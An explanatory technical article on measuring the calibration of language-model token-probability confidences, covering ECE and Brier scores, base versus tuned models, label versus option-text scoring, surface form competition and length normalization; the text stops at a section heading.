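# How Extraction Choices Change Token-Probability Confidence in Chat Models

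## What a token-probability confidence is and how its calibration is measured

Given some text, a large language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. These probabilities exist for every reply, and researchers use them as a measure of confidence. If a model puts 0.9 on its answer to one question and 0.4 on its answer to another, the first answer should be more likely to be right. Calibration is how closely these confidence numbers match the rate at which the answers are right.

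With calibrated confidences, a law firm could accept the answers above some threshold and send the rest to a person. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models with 90 percent accuracy are not interchangeable if only one assigns low confidence to its errors.

Since 2023, a fair amount of evidence has suggested that chat models are worse calibrated than the plain text predictors developers build them from. That evidence depends on how researchers measure confidence, because a model produces a very large number of probabilities and has no single built-in confidence in an answer. Whoever measures calibration must decide which probabilities to read, after what input, and how to combine them. Each of these decisions is an extraction choice, and two reasonable choices can give the same model different confidence in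 the same answer.

### From logits to a confidence

The units a model works with are tokens: whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, single letters. At each position the model computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

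$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The results are all positive and add up to one. For a string of several tokens, the probability is a product, with each factor conditional on the input $x$ and the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiple-choice questions avoid most of the trouble with longer strings, which is why so much calibration research uses them. The usual procedure is to print the question and its options, stop just before the answer, and read the probabilities of the letters. A prompt might look like this:

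```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
A. Sydney
B. Canberra
C. Melbourne
D. Perth
Answer:
```

Each letter is a label for an option. Suppose a model gives the four labels the invented logits below, and the exponentials of all the other tokens' logits add up to 43. The total for the whole vocabulary is then about 215.2.

| Option | Logit | Exponential | Probability over the whole vocabulary | Share among the four labels |
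|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Sydney | 3 | 20.1 | 0.093 | 0.117 |
| B. Canberra | 5 | 148.4 | 0.690 | 0.862 |
| C. Melbourne | 1 | 2.7 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| D. Perth | 0 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

The model correctly chooses B, but the same run gives two confidence values, depending on the calculation. The four labels have a total probability of 0.80, called the label mass. The other 0.20 belongs to tokens that are not labels, such as "The" at the start of a sentence. B's probability read directly is 0.69. Dividing it by the label mass, so that the four options sum to one, gives a renormalized confidence of 0.86.

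A confidence number can come from token probabilities, from asking the model to state a percentage, or from a person's judgment of its hedges and refusals. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly calibrated on another. The model computes token probabilities as part of generating text, so unlike the other two signals, they don't require anyone to elicit or interpret a statement.

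### Base models and tuned models

Developers build a chat model in stages. They first train a network on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which produces a base model. A base model continues documents. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because both patterns occur in its training text. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4* announcement says the base model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions".

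Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into a tuned model. Instruction tuning trains it on example requests with good responses. Preference training pushes it toward responses that people, or a model standing in for people, rate more highly. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of better and worse responses. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Every widely used chat model has had some form of post-training.

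### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$, a fraction $p$ of the answers it gives with confidence $p$ are correct. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*).

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, typically a few hundred, so the Canberra answer at 0.86 is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated on its own. Calibration is also separate from accuracy. A weak model that is right 40 percent of the time and whose confidence is always 0.4 is perfectly calibrated.

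Confidences rarely repeat exactly, so researchers sort the answers by confidence into bins, often ten (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). In each bin they compute the average confidence and the share of right answers. Plotting the share of right answers against the average confidence gives a reliability diagram. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below it mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The plot doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, and Zhu and colleagues caution that a bin with very few can mislead.

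Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It takes the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $M$ is the number of bins and $N$ is the number of answers overall.

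If a bin has 100 answers, all with a confidence of 0.9, and 70 are right, its accuracy is 0.70, the gap is 0.20, and its point lies well below the diagonal. In a test of 500 answers, this bin adds 100/500 × 0.20 = 0.04 to the ECE. If every other bin is perfectly calibrated, the ECE of the whole test is only 0.04, even though the model's answers at 0.9 confidence are wrong three times as often as they should be.

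ECE has other weaknesses. Its value depends on the number and placement of the bins, and overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. ECE can also be zero when the confidences don't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. This happens if every answer is assigned the model's overall accuracy as its confidence, because confidence then equals accuracy in the only occupied bin.

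For that reason many papers also give the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

In the bin above, each of the 70 right answers contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each of the 30 wrong ones contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the average, which is the Brier score, is 0.25. A confidence of 0.5 on every answer would also have scored 0.25, so the overconfidence cancels the benefit of being right 70 percent of the time. A calibrated confidence of 0.7 would have scored 0.21. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.20 gap between confidence and accuracy. The remaining 0.21 is there because right and wrong answers in the bin have the same confidence, and changing that shared value cannot remove it. The Brier score therefore mixes calibration with the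 ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A third statistic, AUROC, measures only that ability. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, so it depends on the order of the confidences and not on their size.

Before applying any of these formulas, researchers must decide which predictions to bin. If they bin only the chosen answers, the Australia question contributes a single entry, a correct answer at 0.86. Binning every option as a separate prediction gives four entries for the same question: the correct answer at 0.86 and three wrong ones at 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01. Published papers use both methods, so ECEs from different papers may not be comparable even when the papers used the same test.

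### The finding that raised the question

Early results on the calibration of language models were good. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four base models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The questions came from every multiple-choice task in BIG Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, and from several other sets, including MMLU, a widely used exam with four-option questions in 57 subjects. The prompt listed the options as (A), (B), (C) and so on and ended with "Answer:", and the researchers read the probabilities the model assigned to the labels.

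In that format, the largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Kadavath and colleagues describe as somewhat adversarial. Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and it improved further when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

The calibration depended partly on the format, though. Kadavath and colleagues thought it crucial for the options to appear in the prompt before the answer. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the 52-billion-parameter model put too little probability on the new option. BIG Bench's default layout, which doesn't label the options with letters, also gave poorer calibration. The result is therefore that large base models are well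 calibrated on multiple-choice questions under a suitable extraction, which the researchers found by trying various formats.

They spent much less time on tuned models. In a brief test, models looked severely miscalibrated after RLHF, but a single temperature adjustment largely corrected this.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the comparison that most later work cites. It shows two reliability diagrams for the same subset of MMLU, one for the GPT-4 base model and one for the model after post-training. Each diagram bins all four answer options (A, B, C and D) by the probability the model gave them. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE is 0.074. OpenAI's announcement called the base model "highly calibrated" and acknowledged that post-training reduced its calibration.

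The difference between the two errors, 0.067, is a calibration gap, meaning the tuned model's calibration error minus its base model's, with the same extraction for both. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes poor calibration after preference training as a universal problem across the models it examined. Developers have mostly not followed OpenAI's example of publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most prominent calibration figures published by any large developer are still two small diagrams of a 2023 model, on part of one exam.

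### Why training might cause it

There is good reason to expect calibration from next-token training, which minimizes cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) for the token that actually came next. Suppose each question in the earlier bin, with 70 right answers out of 100, has two options. At a confidence of 0.9 the average loss is −0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1, or about 0.76. At 0.7 it is about 0.61. Lowering the confidence to match the accuracy lowers the loss, so an overconfident model still has an easy improvement that training has not yet made. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version of this argument, in which the probability of every text the model rates above some threshold is scaled up or down. The slope of the loss with respect to that scaling equals the model's miscalibration at the threshold, so a model at a local minimum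 of the loss has none. This covers only one threshold and is a weaker property than a low ECE. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proves that a model is calibrated exactly when no adjustment from a matching family would reduce its loss. Nobody has fully proved that pretraining finds all the easy adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues make the plausible assumption that it does, and they need this to hold on each test set separately as well as on the training text as a whole.

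Preference training and other reinforcement learning raise the expected reward of the model's responses, which doesn't require its probabilities to match frequencies. Suppose B is right in 70 percent of cases like this one, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the model answers B with probability $q$ and the only alternative otherwise. The expected reward is 0.7$q$ + 0.3(1 − $q$), or 0.3 + 0.4$q$, which is highest at $q$ = 1. Minimizing cross-entropy would give $q$ = 0.7. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which keeps the probability below 1 but doesn't generally bring it to 0.7.

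Instruction tuning normally uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but experiments disagree about its effect on calibration. Zhu and colleagues tuned LLaMA-7B, an open base model, on general instruction data and found that calibration got worse. RLHF afterward left calibration roughly unchanged. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it by three methods on identical data. Supervised training on example answers, the method behind instruction tuning, restored good calibration, with an average ECE of 0.034, while reinforcement learning raised accuracy without fixing the calibration problem. The results may differ because the 2026 training data covered the same seven benchmark tasks used for testing, whereas Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions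 and tested on other material. Cross-entropy pulls confidence toward the frequencies in the training data, which does not ensure good calibration on other kinds of questions.

### The choices a measurement involves

All of this makes it believable that post-training damages calibration. It doesn't establish how much of a reported gap is damage, because every such gap also depends on how someone read the probabilities. A person measuring confidence has to settle at least the following, roughly in this order:

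1. Which string to score. For the Australia question it could be the label "B", the text "Canberra", or both together.
2. How to handle length. A string of several tokens has a probability that shrinks with every token, so many researchers divide its log-probability by its length, counted in tokens, bytes or characters.
3. Where to read the probability, and whether to normalize it. The label might be the first token of the reply, or it might come after an opening such as "The answer is". Once there, B can count as 0.69 or as 0.86.
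4. The details of the prompt: a space before the label, solved examples or none, letters or numbers as labels, the order of the options.
5. Whether to wrap the question in the chat template, the special tokens and layout that mark the user's and the assistant's turns in a tuned model's input.
6. The temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Values below 1 sharpen the distribution, and values above 1 flatten it.

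Using the same settings for the base model and the tuned model can still favor one of them. A prompt that stops at "Answer:" suits the base model, which is trained to continue documents. Post-training has taught the chat model to open with a sentence, so it may put much less of its probability on the labels at that position. The chat template has the opposite problem, since a base model has little or no training on it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) noticed that earlier studies had evaluated tuned models only in the chat format, and asked whether those models are miscalibrated in general or only when they follow that format.

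The same doubt applies to every extraction choice on the list. GPT-4's gap was 0.067, and a single choice that raised the tuned model's ECE by 0.03 or 0.04 without changing the base model's would account for about half of a gap that size. How much of the miscalibration reported in tuned models comes from these choices, separately and together, and how much remains when researchers make them well?

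## Scoring the answer letter or the text of the option

Researchers can score a multiple-choice option by its label ("B") or its text ("Canberra"). They use both methods, sometimes under the same benchmark name. The choice usually changes the prompt too, so the two confidence scores come from different inputs.

### The two procedures

Label scoring is the method already shown for the Australia question. It needs only a single run of the model.

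Text scoring normally leaves the options out of the prompt, a layout many papers call the cloze format:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Answer:
```

The options come in afterwards, one at a time, as possible continuations. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, set out the steps as they appear in the lm-evaluation-harness, the widely used open-source testing library they develop:

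1. Append the option's text to the prompt.
2. Run the model on the combined string, which gives a probability distribution at every position.
3. At each position inside the option, look up the log-probability of the token that is there.
4. Add these log-probabilities.

To get a confidence, a researcher does this for all four options, exponentiates the sums, and divides each result by their total. The invented numbers below show the outcome and include two columns used in a later correction.

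| Option text | Probability after the question | Share among the four texts | Probability after "Answer:" alone | Ratio of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.002 | 50 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.0005 | 600 |
| Melbourne | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 20 |
| Perth | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 10 |

The model chooses Canberra either way, but its renormalized confidence is 0.86 with the labels and 0.70 with the option texts. The four texts have a total probability of 0.43. Much of the remaining probability is on replies such as "The capital is Canberra", which are correct but match none of the options.

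A hybrid method lists the options in the prompt and scores the text of each one. Biderman and colleagues note that the harness used this method for MMLU until version 0.4.0.

### What a label's probability depends on

To put its probability on B, a model has to favor Canberra and connect it with the letter B. Weaker models often fail to make that connection. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open base model, on ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions. The model got 72.4 percent right when scored on the text of the options and 26.5 percent when scored on the answer letters. Guessing would get about 25 percent right.

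Models learn to use answer labels during training. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, found that a 7-billion-parameter base model's label accuracy on MMLU stayed at chance for roughly the first 400 billion training tokens, while text scoring already gave a useful signal. Once a model can use labels, they usually give the higher score. Llama3-70B, for example, reached 93.7 percent with labels and 69.0 percent with texts on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of science questions. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, found that labels overtook texts at a much smaller model size in the newer Qwen3 family. Averaged over five benchmarks, the 0.6-billion-parameter model did better with texts (51.8 percent against 40.7), and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better with labels (68.8 against 59.2).

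A model's ability to connect letters with contents affects its measured calibration, and accuracy tables don't show this effect. On a four-option question, a model that cannot make the connection may put about 0.25 on each label. It will then be right about a quarter of the time, so its ECE will be close to zero. If tuning teaches the model to use labels, its confidence rises well above 0.25 and its calibration error can be larger. Part of the measured calibration gap then comes from learning the format.

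For models that do have the skill, there is a good theoretical reason to prefer labels. In a document with a question, lettered options and an answer key, the token after "Answer:" is normally the correct letter, so a base model that predicts this token with the right frequencies is also calibrated about the answer.

With text scoring, a model can predict text perfectly and still assign probabilities that are poor measures of confidence. Suppose 30 percent of documents continue the bare question with "Canberra" and most of the others use a full sentence that says the same thing. A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 has predicted the text perfectly, but 0.30 is far too low as a confidence that Canberra is the capital. Renormalizing over the four options fixes this only if right and wrong answers lose the same fraction of their probability to other wordings.

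### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. A model spreads its probability over every string that could come next, so different wordings of one answer compete for it. Their main example is a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "Whirlpool bath", but a language model is much more likely to write "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. A wrong answer can also score higher because its wording is more common. Holtzman and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but gives "Canada" the higher probability when the right option is written as "U.S. of A."

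A trivial change in wording can greatly change an answer's probability. In one of their examples, the model assigns a log-probability of about −16 to "it was 3 AM" as the reason a bar closed. The equally good reason "it was 3:30AM" gets about −20, which makes it roughly 55 times less likely.

The same thing can happen with the Australia question. If option B read "The city of Canberra", its probability might fall from 0.30 to 0.003. Sydney's renormalized confidence would jump to 0.75, and the measurement would record a confident mistake even though the model can answer the question correctly. The new wording would hardly change the result of label scoring.

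Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out a limit on the effect of this competition. Alternative wordings of the options can have at most the probability left over from the listed texts. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition cannot have changed the choice. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could raise "puddle" only to 0.45, so "whirlpool bath" would stay ahead. In the Australia table, the remainder is 0.57 and the gap is 0.20, so competition could have changed the choice.

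Even when the choice is safe, the confidence may not be exact. In the bath example, the renormalized value is 0.61, but the true figure, counting all wordings, could be from 0.55 (if the remainder belongs to "puddle") to 0.65 (if it belongs to "whirlpool bath"). For Canberra, the range is 0.30 to 0.87. Adding up the probabilities of every wording would give the exact figure, but nobody can list them all, and grouping sampled answers by meaning only approximates the sum.

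Listing the options in the prompt removes most of the competition, because the model can see which wording to use. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that with listed options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5 percent of instruction-tuned models' choices. But showing the options substantially lowered accuracy for some base models, including OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3 model.

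### Subtracting the probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction for texts that are rare or common in themselves. It subtracts the log-probability the text would have without the question:

$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_0)$$

Here $y$ is the option's text, $x$ is the full prompt and $x_0$ is a short neutral prompt such as "Answer:". The score, a form of pointwise mutual information, measures how much the question raises the probability of the text. The last column of the Australia table gives the same quantity before taking logarithms. The question makes "Canberra" 600 times more likely, and "Sydney" only 50 times. If the wording "The city of Canberra" is 100 times less likely than "Canberra" both with and without the question, its ratio is still 600, so the correct answer still scores higher than "Sydney".

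The correction often improves accuracy. With the largest GPT-3 model and no solved examples, it raised the score on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 percent. But it lowered the score on ARC-Easy from 73.5 to 63.3 percent. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers in ARC-Easy tend to be stock phrases, so the correction removes useful evidence by discounting a text's ordinary probability. They also note that the correction cannot handle "all of the above", because the model never sees the options together.

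Holtzman and colleagues have weaker evidence that competition between wordings explains the gains than that the gains exist. They removed this competition from a set of cause-and-effect questions by reversing each one, so that the options became the context and the model always scored the same final string. For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy on the reversed questions was 83.6 percent, slightly below the 85.2 percent of plain text scoring on the originals and well below the 89.2 percent of the corrected scores. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the shortfall to less natural phrasing after the reversal, but it could also mean that the correction helps for some other reason. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the correction generally reduces accuracy for models that benefit from having the options in the prompt, as tuned models usually do.

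The corrected scores also can't be used directly as confidences, because they are ratios that can exceed 1, as all four do in the table. Renormalizing them gives Canberra 600/680, or 0.88. By Bayes' rule, this is the right confidence if all four options were equally likely before the question. That assumption may be sensible for an exam, but next-token training gives no reason to expect the renormalized score to match the rate of right answers.

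### What happened when researchers compared the methods

Oh and Hwang (2024) tested this choice most directly in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* They compared base and tuned versions of seven open models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B, OLMo-7B and Qwen2-72B. The questions came from ARC-Easy, HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a passage), MedMCQA (medical exams), MMLU and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), and the prompts included no solved examples.

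Oh and Hwang extracted confidence in three ways. The first adds up the scores of all the tokens in an option's text, the second uses only the lowest-scoring token, and the third uses the score of the option's letter. They introduced the lowest-token method because options often have nearly the same content, such as four masses that differ only in the exponent. The sum may not have needed this fix, since a shared opening contributes the same amount to every option and cancels when the scores are renormalized. With the lowest-token method, all the options tie if the lowest-scoring token is in the shared part.

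Oh and Hwang also used two error measures. One was ECE. The other, static calibration error (SCE), counts the probability of every option, in separate bins for each of the $K$ option positions:

$$\text{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{mk}|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_{mk}) - \text{conf}(B_{mk})\bigr|$$

$B_{mk}$ is the set of questions for which option $k$'s confidence falls in bin $m$, and its accuracy is the share of those questions for which option $k$ is correct.

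| Extraction | Error measure | Change from base to tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the text's tokens | ECE | Fell for some pairs, including OLMo-7B and Qwen2-72B on HellaSwag and Llama-3-8B on MMLU humanities |
| Sum over the text's tokens | SCE | Rose, or changed very little |
| Lowest token of the text | SCE | Fell by 1 to 6 percent for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on HellaSwag and PIQA |
| Letter | SCE | Rose for every pair on every task |

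So for some pairs, whether tuning helped or harmed calibration depended on how Oh and Hwang measured it. They conclude that tuning consistently harms calibration under stricter conditions (letters together with SCE). The consistency supports their conclusion, since an accident of measurement would be unlikely to point the same way for seven models. But a stricter test isn't necessarily more accurate, and there are two reasons to doubt that the letter results measure only damage from tuning.

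Oh and Hwang report relative changes, so a model that starts with a small error can show a large percentage rise even when the absolute rise is modest. GPT-4's error, for example, rose by 0.067, an increase of more than 900 percent.

The other is that the rise tends to be larger when the base model handles letters poorly. OLMo-7B had the largest rise on every task, and Llama-2-7B came second on all but MedMCQA. Oh and Hwang attribute the stable ranking mainly to the data and algorithms used in tuning, but the base models also differ in how well they handle letters. Gu and colleagues tested base models from five of the same seven lines on ten benchmarks, scoring both labels and texts. Scoring labels gave better accuracy than scoring texts on none of the ten for OLMo-7B, one for Llama-2-7B, six each for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and eight for Llama-3-70B. On most of Oh and Hwang's tasks, the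 rises follow the same order, from largest for OLMo-7B to smallest for Llama-3-70B. Five models are too few to prove much, and Gu and colleagues used five solved examples while Oh and Hwang used none. Still, one would expect this pattern if part of the rise came from tuned models learning to put more probability on a single letter.

All seven models also date from 2023 or the first half of 2024, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a common part of post-training. The comparison shows that the extraction method can change the sign of a calibration gap, but it does not show how large the gap is in current models.

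### Newer measurements

Work from 2026 has mostly measured calibration by scoring either answer letters or option text, not both. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three benchmarks, using normalized likelihoods for the candidate answers. ECE was higher for the instruction-tuned version in all nine comparisons. On MMLU, it rose from 0.044 to 0.213 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.005 to 0.059 for Llama-3.1-8B. The smallest rise was from 0.080 to 0.085, for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy. These results are probably evidence about scoring letters, because the Qwen base model's 71.8 percent accuracy on MMLU is much more typical of prompts that list the options.

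*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports the opposite result for the same Qwen pair. The models had to name the purpose of a user's request, and confidence was computed from the log-probabilities of the text they generated. On 500 requests, ECE was 0.173 for the base model and 0.066 for the tuned one. Across 41 models, the study did not find that instruction tuning generally worsened calibration. Surface form competition is a plausible reason, since a base model may divide its probability among several names for the same purpose, while a tuned model has learned to answer in the form the prompt requests. But the tasks differ as well as the scored text, so comparing this result with that of Proskurina and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

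Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty*, came closer to holding the questions fixed. They tested 15 pairs of base and tuned models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, on the same general-knowledge questions in multiple-choice and open form. They used label probabilities for the multiple-choice form and measures computed over the model's own written answer for the open form. Overall, they found that instruction tuning significantly degraded calibration. Because the open-form measures apply to the model's own answer, they don't show how well calibrated the probabilities of the listed option texts are.

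The Qwen3 experiments by Sood and Savelka help explain why label and text scoring could diverge after tuning. They trained models to answer multiple-choice prompts with the correct letter, then scored the option texts in a prompt that didn't list the options. On HellaSwag, this training raised the smallest model's label accuracy from 25.6 to 78.5 percent. Its accuracy when choosing the text with the highest total log-probability stayed at about 36 percent, so the training had changed how the model chose letters but barely changed how it ranked the texts. Larger models showed the same split. For example, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 93.9 percent with labels and 68.3 percent with texts, even after dividing by length.

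Sood and Savelka measured accuracy, not calibration, and they trained on one benchmark at a time, which is much narrower than the post-training of a chat model. But if general tuning works similarly, a small calibration gap under text scoring may only mean that text scoring doesn't capture the behavior that tuning changed. Oh and Hwang's comparison should be repeated on current models, with absolute errors for both answer letters and option text.

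### What evaluation standards prescribe

Testing frameworks differ in what they score, for reasons that mostly concern accuracy. According to *Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024), OpenCompass compared the probabilities of the letters, the lm-evaluation-harness scored the letter followed by the option's text, and Stanford's HELM had the model generate an answer and checked whether it matched. Published scores for the same model could therefore differ widely. Gu and colleagues cite scores for Llama3-8B on ARC-Challenge of 60.2 percent using the option texts and 78.6 percent using the answer letters, both with 25 solved examples.

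OLMES, the standard that Gu and colleagues developed at the Allen Institute for AI, requires evaluators to score every model by both answer letter and option text, then report the better score. It requires both because small or partly trained models may have learned the material before they can use labels, while text scoring understates what strong models can do. For text scoring, OLMES sets the adjustment for each benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, where the options tend to contain unusual words, it subtracts the option's log-probability without the question. On most other benchmarks, it divides the log-probability by the option's length. Yes/no answers need neither adjustment. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of open models, follows this standard for its base models.

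The harness leaves more to the user. Its developers set a default for each benchmark. Biderman and colleagues explain that the default is preferably a procedure that model developers agree on, and otherwise a clear official implementation. They regard model developers as harder to persuade than evaluators. Many model developers also don't release their models in the form they report on, so others have to copy their methods to get comparable numbers. In the configurations that Biderman and colleagues published, the usual ARC task scores the option texts and the usual MMLU task scores the letters. Switching between the two methods takes a two-line change.

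Neither rule suits calibration. Reporting the better score could mean using text scoring for a base model and label scoring for its tuned version. The difference between their ECEs would then reflect both tuning and extraction. Averaging ECE over several benchmarks at the harness defaults would similarly combine two kinds of confidence.

### When each procedure is defensible

Label scoring is the better default for comparing a current base model with its tuned version on multiple-choice questions. The prompt shows all the options, wording matters much less, and next-token training gives some reason to expect the base model to be calibrated. This default applies only if the base model can use labels, so its label accuracy should be well above chance and clearly no worse than its accuracy with text scoring. For a model like OLMo-7B, a low ECE on labels may only reflect guessing evenly among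 the options.

Text scoring suits small or partly trained models that fail this check. It also suits applications that never show the model a list of options, as long as each answer has one standard short form, such as "yes" and "no" or a fixed set of category names. It works poorly for long options that can be paraphrased in many ways, and for "none of the above", which has no sensible probability as a continuation of a question. Subtracting the option's probability without the question is reasonable for choosing among oddly worded options, but the result needs to be fitted on labeled data before it is used as a confidence.

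The hybrid avoids most of the competition between wordings, but it scores an unnatural reply, since lettered options encourage the model to answer with a letter. Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored 48.3 percent on MMLU this way and 58.6 percent with labels. Measuring a calibration gap on four-option questions with both labels and texts takes at most five runs per question for each model. If the gap is positive with one and negative with the other, neither result alone supports a claim that tuning improved or damaged calibration.

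## Length normalization for answers of several tokens

A label such as "B" is normally a single token, but option texts and free answers often have several. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Four tokens at 0.6 each give a probability of 0.13, and twenty give 0.00004. A long correct answer can score below a short wrong one just because it is longer.

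These low numbers are correct as probabilities, because there are far more long strings than short ones and the probabilities of all strings must sum to 1. But the numbers are poor measures of confidence, so many researchers adjust the score for the answer's length, which is called length normalization.

### The formulas

The adjustments all start from the raw sum of the log-probabilities, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer $y$:

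$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The most common one divides the sum by the number of tokens:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{T}, \qquad e^{s_{\text{mean}}} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)^{1/T}$$

The exponential of the mean log-probability per token is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity, another common score, is one divided by this geometric mean.

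The number of tokens depends on how a model's tokenizer splits words. For example, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, counted an average of 1.64 tokens per category name in one dataset for Llama 3.1, and 1.93 for the older GPT-J. Dividing by the number of bytes or characters, $b(y)$, avoids this dependence:

$$s_{\text{byte}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{b(y)}$$

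Machine translation has a milder version. A translation system that searches for the highest raw sum tends to prefer translations that are too short, while dividing by the full length can favor ones that are too long. Google's 2016 translation system used a softened length penalty:

$$s_{\text{pen}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{\bigl((5+T)/6\bigr)^{\alpha}}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the raw sum, and larger values correct more strongly for length. Developers tune $\alpha$ for translation quality, so it has no connection with calibration.

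The choice of formula can change which option scores highest. Suppose we replace Perth, option D in the Australia question, with Queanbeyan, a small city next to Canberra. "Canberra" is one token with a log-probability of −1.2, and "Queanbeyan" is four tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 each. The last column shows the values renormalized over just these two options.

| Score | Canberra | Queanbeyan | Renormalized confidence |
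|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sum | −1.2 | −2.0 | 0.69 and 0.31 |
| Per-token mean | −1.2 | −0.5 | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Per-byte mean (8 and 10 bytes) | −0.15 | −0.20 | 0.51 and 0.49 |
| Length penalty, α = 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.57 | 0.59 and 0.41 |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row, but the raw sum gives the right answer with a confidence of 0.69, while the per-token mean gives the wrong one with 0.67.

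Tokens in an answer also rarely have equal probabilities. Once a model has written the first token of "Queanbeyan", the other three are nearly certain. If the first token has a log-probability of −1.97 and the others have −0.01 each, the sum is still −2.0 and the mean is still −0.5. Averaging divides the first token's penalty by four, even though the last three tokens add almost no information.

### When normalization helps and when it hurts

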